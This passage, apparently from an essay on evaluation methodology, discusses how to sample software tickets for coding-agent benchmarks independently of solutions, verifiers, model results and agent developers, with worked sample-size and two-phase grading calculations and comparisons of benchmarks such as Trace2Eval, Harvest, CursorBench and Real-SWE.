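Luck during installation is probably the best option. When a setup agent has one attempt at each project, luck partly decides which projects get in, and that luck has little to do with how hard their bugs are. An evaluator could give the failed projects more attempts, then compare agents' scores on the recovered tasks with their scores on the original ones. That would give a credible estimate for projects that narrowly missed inclusion. But a request that the maintainers declined would be left out even if installation succeeded, so the model could cover it only by extending the assumed curve to a kind of task for which there is no data.

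## How tasks could be sampled independently of their solutions

A small random sample of excluded tasks narrows the range of possible scores more than most assumptions do. An evaluator could go further and draw tickets at random as they arrive, before anyone knows which will get a fix. None of the benchmarks described so far does this, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

### Four kinds of independence

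Sampling is independent of a fact about a ticket if changing that fact would not change the ticket's chance of being selected. Tickets can still have different chances from one another. For example, an evaluator could give security reports twice the usual chance of selection and correct for it by weighting.

For an agent benchmark, the draw should be independent of four things:

- Whether a solution exists. A ticket that nobody ever fixes has the same chance as one with a merged fix.
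- Whether a verifier exists. A ticket with no usable tests has the same chance as one with good tests.
- How models perform. Tickets stay in even if current agents solve all of them or none.
- Who built the agent. Its developer doesn't choose the tickets, write the checks or see them in advance.

A benchmark can have one kind of independence without the others. SWE-bench's tasks were chosen without using agents' results, for example, but every task needed a solution and tests. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system whose benchmarks depend on model results. An AI agent assembles a benchmark from a software team's past code changes, runs models of known relative strength on it and revises it until the stronger models pass more tasks than the weaker ones. This check catches very noisy benchmarks, but as the paper acknowledges, a benchmark may pass because of those models' quirks. If a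 weaker model happened to be better at the team's real work, the system would keep revising the benchmark until it no longer showed that result.

An evaluator still needs a way to grade each ticket, but looks for one only after the tickets are drawn. A ticket that nobody can grade therefore stays in the count as unevaluated.

### A protocol for software tickets

For software tickets, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

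1. Fix the population, such as every ticket that reaches one company between January and June.
2. List all of these tickets, including those from staff and automated monitors.
3. Give each ticket a known chance of selection and make the draw when it arrives, before anybody has dealt with it.
4. Save the state at arrival, including the original text, the code, the tools and the other tickets on file.
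5. After a fixed wait, such as six months, record whether each selected ticket was fixed, duplicate, invalid, short of information, declined or still open.
6. Run the agent on the saved state. Then have reviewers judge its response without knowing who or what produced it, or have experts write new tests.
7. Report the results for each outcome, with the share of tickets that nobody could evaluate.

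A full list of issues can look very different from the issues that reach a benchmark. In *IssueLighter*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected issues from three Python projects (pandas, scikit-learn and mypy) that were opened since August 8, 2025 and closed by March 8, 2026. After they removed issues from maintainers and scripts, and a few that got no response, 588 remained. Of these, 68 were duplicates. Two researchers read the discussions of the other 520 and judged 257 invalid, meaning the maintainers did not accept the main claim. Only 263 of the 588 issues (45%) were both valid and new, and a benchmark of merged fixes would come almost entirely from that group.

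Requiring tickets to be resolved by a fixed date, as SWE-bench-Live does, favors those that are resolved quickly. Choosing tickets by arrival date and giving each the same amount of time to be resolved removes this bias.

The list should also record who reported each bug. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes a set of 178 bugs from Google's issue tracker. With 20 attempts per bug, an agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the tests for 73% of the 100 bugs reported by machines and 25.6% of the 78 reported by people. Its overall rate was 52%, but the same rates for each group would give 30% overall in a workload where people report 90% of the bugs.

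Saving the state when a task arrives matters because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where developers share one very large code repository. Search tools cover only recent versions of the code, and programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days. *REAP* therefore takes the current code and undoes the change that solved the task. This works only if somebody has solved the task, so an evaluator who also wants unsolved tasks has to save a copy when each task arrives.

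The ticket's text can change too. Ran and colleagues used each issue's edit history to recover the wording from before any maintainer revised it. The saved state should also include earlier tickets, because an agent can't recognize a duplicate without them.

Somebody has to read each discussion to record the outcome, since labels are unreliable. Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, read a random sample of 400 of the 44,376 issues labeled "wontfix" in GitHub's most popular projects. In about 35%, the maintainers had made a judgment, for example that the request was too difficult or that a workaround was good enough. Another 25% had received no real discussion, 8% were duplicates and 7% were not in English.

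Maintainers can also be wrong about a ticket. Ran and colleagues challenged four maintainer decisions using evidence that an AI agent had gathered, and the maintainers agreed with each challenge. Reviewers should therefore treat the recorded outcome as evidence rather than assume it is correct. If maintainers closed a ticket without discussion but the bug it describes is real, an agent that fixes the bug has done good work.

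Suppose an evaluator draws 400 tickets and gets the following results.

| Outcome | Tickets drawn | Tickets evaluated | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 180 | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| Duplicate | 48 | 46 | 23 (50%) |
| Invalid | 92 | 85 | 34 (40%) |
| Needs information | 40 | 36 | 18 (50%) |
| Declined | 24 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Still open | 16 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| All | 400 | 342 | 189 (55%) |

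This agent would score 70% on a benchmark made up only of tickets that had been fixed. Its success rate on the full draw is between 47%, if it failed all 58 tickets that nobody could evaluate, and 62%, if it succeeded on all of them.

### Cheap labels on many tickets, expert grades on a few

Expert grading is likely to be the most expensive step. Two-phase sampling reduces the cost by combining a cheap label for every ticket in a large sample, usually from a language model, with expert grades for a random subset. If every ticket has the same chance of getting an expert grade, the estimate is

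average cheap label on all tickets + average of (expert grade − cheap label) on the graded tickets.

Suppose a model grades an agent's responses to 2,000 tickets and accepts 70% of them. Experts grade the responses to a random 200 of those tickets, and their acceptance rate is 18 percentage points lower than the model's on the same 200. The estimated share of all 2,000 responses that experts would accept is then 52%. A poor model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the random subset is used to estimate the model's average error and correct for it.

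Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert grades this design needs. Let n₀ be the number needed without cheap labels, N the number of tickets with cheap labels, and R² the share of the variation in expert grades that the labels explain. Kim's formula can be rearranged as

n = n₀(1 − R²) × N/(N − n₀R²).

In Kim's example, an evaluator who would otherwise need 200 expert grades needs 65 if N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7. Adding more cheap labels cannot reduce the number below n₀(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

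The number of expert readings saved depends heavily on what the labels measure. Ran and colleagues built an agent that sorted their tickets into valid and invalid with 96.2% accuracy. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, R² would be about 0.85. With the agent's labels on 3,850 tickets, an evaluator could estimate the share of valid tickets from about 60 expert readings instead of 385. The agent may do worse on new tickets, because the researchers based its instructions on causes of invalidity they had found in the same 520 tickets.

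Language models are much less reliable at judging agents' work. If half of the work is correct, even the best judge in *BOBA*, Claude Opus 5.5, has an R² of only about 0.04, and the evaluator would still need about 370 expert grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that a corrected model judge gives a more precise estimate than human grades alone only under some conditions. Two-phase sampling is therefore an inexpensive way to learn the mix of incoming tickets, but so far it does little to reduce the expert grading of agents' work on them.

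Evaluators can also have experts grade a larger share of the kinds of ticket on which the model is least reliable. In Kim's examples, this reduced the total number of expert grades by at most 12.9% compared with grading the same share of every kind.

### How many tickets an evaluator needs

For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

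The two 0.5s assume a success rate of 50%, which gives the largest margin of error. The required sample is smaller if it covers much of the population. A company that receives 1,000 tickets in a year and wants to know only about that year needs to sample about 278 of them.

An evaluator who wants to generalize to many projects will often draw repositories first and then several tickets from each. Tickets from one repository tend to have similar results, like tasks from one WebArena template, so the required number of tickets grows by the same factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tickets per repository and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the evaluator needs about 1,080 tickets from 108 repositories.

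Taking one ticket from each of 385 repositories would need fewer tickets but more than three times as many working installations. If installing a repository costs A and running and grading one ticket costs B, the cheapest number of tickets per repository is

m = √[(A/B) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With a ρ of 0.2, the best number of tickets per repository is ten when an installation costs 25 times as much as a ticket, and two when they cost the same.

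These calculations assume that evaluators can run every ticket they draw. If they can run only 20%, they could draw 1,925 tickets to get 385 they can run, but the 5-point margin would apply only to runnable tickets. If the agent solved 60% of those, its success rate on all tickets could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, before accounting for sampling error.

Getting more of the selected tickets to run is usually a better use of the money. If evaluators draw 385 tickets and get 60% of them working, they have 231 results. The margin of error grows from 5 points to 6.4, but the range caused by missing tickets shrinks from 80 points to 40. This improvement is realistic. In tests by Badertdinov and colleagues, repeated attempts more than doubled the share of repositories that an agent could install.

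Survey researchers can save effort by choosing a random subset of the people who don't respond and trying much harder to reach them. An evaluator could do the same with tickets that won't run. Suppose that 77 of 385 tickets run and 308 don't. Engineers choose 60 of the 308 at random and get 54 working by hand. Because the 60 represent all 308, the 6 that still don't run represent about 8% of the 385 tickets. If the agent solves 60% of the tickets that ran at once and 30% of the repaired ones, its overall success rate is between 34% and 42%, with an additional sampling error of about 9 points. Without the repaired tickets, the range would be 12% to 92%.

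### Benchmarks drawn from usage logs

Companies that run coding agents already have long logs of real requests, and several benchmarks now draw on them. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a random draw. It started with about 20,000 sessions in which people used an online coding agent in June and July 2026, sampled at random in roughly equal numbers each day. Requests from quiet days were therefore more likely to be picked than those from busy days, but weighting by the daily totals would correct for this.

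Of these sessions, 14,603 involved code. About half of those had an assigned task type, and 13.8% of that half were bug fixes, compared with 67.4% of the 1,531 tasks in three versions of SWE-bench.

The later stages were not random. An algorithm picked 300 sessions to match the mix of task types, technical fields and user roles in the coding sessions. Screening then cut these to 129 by removing trivial edits, requests for information, duplicates, tasks that needed unavailable private files or online accounts, and tasks that seemed unlikely to separate strong agents from weak ones. The selection can therefore match the real mix of task types but differ from real work in difficulty. If Shi and colleagues had drawn sessions at random within each category and reported the unusable ones, they would have kept the right mix and learned how much of the work they could not evaluate.

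*Trace2Eval* shows that a task can enter a benchmark without a reference solution or existing tests. AI agents reconstructed the user's files and software from a log of the user's session, then replayed the recorded commands to see whether they gave the same results. A language model used the code and evidence from running it to score each agent's attempt at the task on 11 qualities, such as whether it met the requirements and whether the program ran.

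Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called Harvest from requests to Meta's own coding assistant. They kept single-message requests that had led to a merged change with at least one fail-to-pass test, provided the developer had kept some of the assistant's code. This filtering reduced tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks, of which the five models tested solved between 42.9% and 58.2%. The requests are real and often informal, but the assistant had already produced something useful for each one. Requests it got completely wrong are missing, and models would probably do worse on those.

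CursorBench's tasks have a similar source. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, describes them as ambiguous, multi-file work from real sessions. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the company finds them by tracing committed code back to the request that produced it, which excludes requests that never led to committed code. Cursor also uses the benchmark to improve its own products, and Epoch AI takes its published results from Cursor's leaderboard. The scores may well be accurate, but Cursor has a conflict of interest because it both chooses the tasks and sells agents.

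Other projects keep the sessions that are easiest to turn into tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that requires 100 to 5,000 changed lines outside the tests and drops documentation updates and work that depends on passwords or unusual hardware. *SWE-Together* (2026) keeps sessions that an AI agent can rebuild with a working environment and fixed tests, then has a simulated user supply corrections and new requirements. The simulated user restores some of the conversation that most benchmarks leave out, but sessions that fail the screening are still excluded.

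Even a perfectly random sample from a usage log would miss some work. People give an agent the tasks they think it can do, so the log depends on their experience with earlier models. A company's ticket list is less affected because customers and staff report problems regardless of who will fix them.

### Licensed code, fresh scrapes and expert-written tasks

In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the vendor Specific Labs presents a benchmark of tasks from private code it licensed from companies. In one task, the agent must fix an invoicing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The environment includes a working imitation of the tax service and a ledger database, which benchmarks limited to a single container usually leave out. The best of eight agents, built on Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts.

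Licensing keeps the answers off the public internet, but it doesn't make the sample random. Specific Labs looked for companies with many users, strong engineering teams and demanding workloads. It also required that agents be able to find or infer everything the verifier checks. Each agent attempted each task eight times, but the published results cover only ten tasks, so a score could misestimate an agent's performance on similar tasks by as much as 30 points.

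The table compares these approaches by whether they select tasks independently of each of the four things. "Unclear" means the published description isn't enough to tell.

| Approach | Existing solution | Existing verifier | Model results | Developer of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed scrapes (SWE-bench-Live, SWE-rebench V2) | No | No | Mostly, but an agent must install the project | Yes |
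| Licensed private code (Real-SWE) | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Sampled sessions (Trace2Eval) | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Unclear |
| Sessions with merged code (Harvest) | No | No | No | Yes, for the models tested |
| Sessions with committed code (CursorBench) | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Expert-written suites | Usually not | Usually not | Varies | Varies |
| Random draw of arriving tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if outsiders run it |

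Refreshed scrapes still apply the old filters, and experts still rarely write tasks that they can't solve or grade.

### Whether a benchmark needs to be representative

Many good tests are not representative. A driving examiner may ask for an emergency stop even though drivers rarely make one. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can repair damaged databases should likewise give it damaged databases. If such repairs make up 1% of a company's tickets, a random sample of 385 tickets would contain about four, too few to measure the agent's ability.

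OpenAI had this kind of question in mind when it called for experienced developers to build new benchmarks "specifically to test model capabilities". It uses evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and that decision can depend on the hardest things the model can do. OpenAI also argued that scraped tasks are unreliable because people wrote the tickets, code and tests for one another, often over long discussions. The tickets, code and tests often don't match when someone turns them into a benchmark task.

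That is a strong argument for writing new tests, but a weaker one for having experts invent the tasks. Benchmark builders could pick tickets at random and have experienced developers write the checks for each one. The tests would then fit the request, and the choice of tasks would not depend on what the developers found interesting or solvable. The main drawback is that builders would have less control over difficulty, and many random tickets will be too easy to show what the best models can do.

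Random draws also rank agents less efficiently than the medium-difficulty tasks that Ndzomga recommends. A company choosing between two agents might therefore start with those tasks. It would still need a random draw from its own tickets to estimate how much of the work the better agent could take over, or to check that the ranking holds on tickets that benchmarks exclude.

But no random draw represents all users. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in programming tools made by their employer, JetBrains. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but 44.8% of the messages in the JetBrains data. The other messages included planning, reviews and questions about the code. Three public collections of sessions had visibly different mixes of work from the JetBrains data and from one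 another. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so benchmark makers should name their intended users and measure what those users do.

A mismatch with real use doesn't always change a benchmark's scores. Slinko and colleagues took 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and revealed the requirements over several messages, as real users often do. This roughly doubled the agents' costs but had no consistent effect on how many tasks they solved. They kept the same tasks and tests, so the result is evidence about how users deliver requests and doesn't show whether leaving out unsolved tickets affects scores.

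Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used convenience samples, which are items chosen because they were easy to get. They recommend random or stratified sampling instead and argue that a small, well-designed set can be more informative than a large one. Benchmark makers who can't sample this way can at least be specific about their claims. Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record that states what work the tasks represent, under what conditions the agent does it, what the work should produce and how much of that output the score measures.

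### Ground truth, privacy and cost

Real tickets don't come with a reliable answer, and people may disagree about the right response. Two of the *REAP* researchers agreed in only 70% of cases on whether a test was relevant to a code change. Agreement was higher on a broader question in *Trace2Eval*, where human graders agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a piece of work met a minimum standard on each quality, and the model judge did about as well (93.0%). An evaluator could therefore ask reviewers a simple question, such as whether the response was acceptable, and count tickets on which they can't agree as unevaluated. If these tickets make up a large share of the sample, they show a lack of agreement about the work that a benchmark of clear tasks would hide.

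Privacy is harder to deal with, because tickets and sessions may contain customers' data, passwords or trade secrets. Shi and colleagues used only sessions from people who had agreed to research use, removed sensitive details and did not publish the full collection. A random draw from people who consent can still be biased if those with confidential work tend to refuse. Jha and colleagues could not release their tasks because the tasks contain Meta's code, so outsiders can't check the results. As a compromise, an outside auditor could draw and grade the tickets inside the company, then publish only the counts for each outcome.

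Writing tests for a full random sample also takes a lot of work. At two hours each, as for a typical OSWorld verifier, tests for 385 tickets would take 770 hours, or about 19 weeks of one person's time. Tests for 1,080 tickets would take more than a year, and setting up the environments would take additional time in both cases. An AI company could easily pay for this work, but a small research group might not be able to.

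A faster option is to keep an existing benchmark for the tickets that would qualify and grade only 100 of the others, chosen at random. At the same rate, the grading would take about 200 hours.
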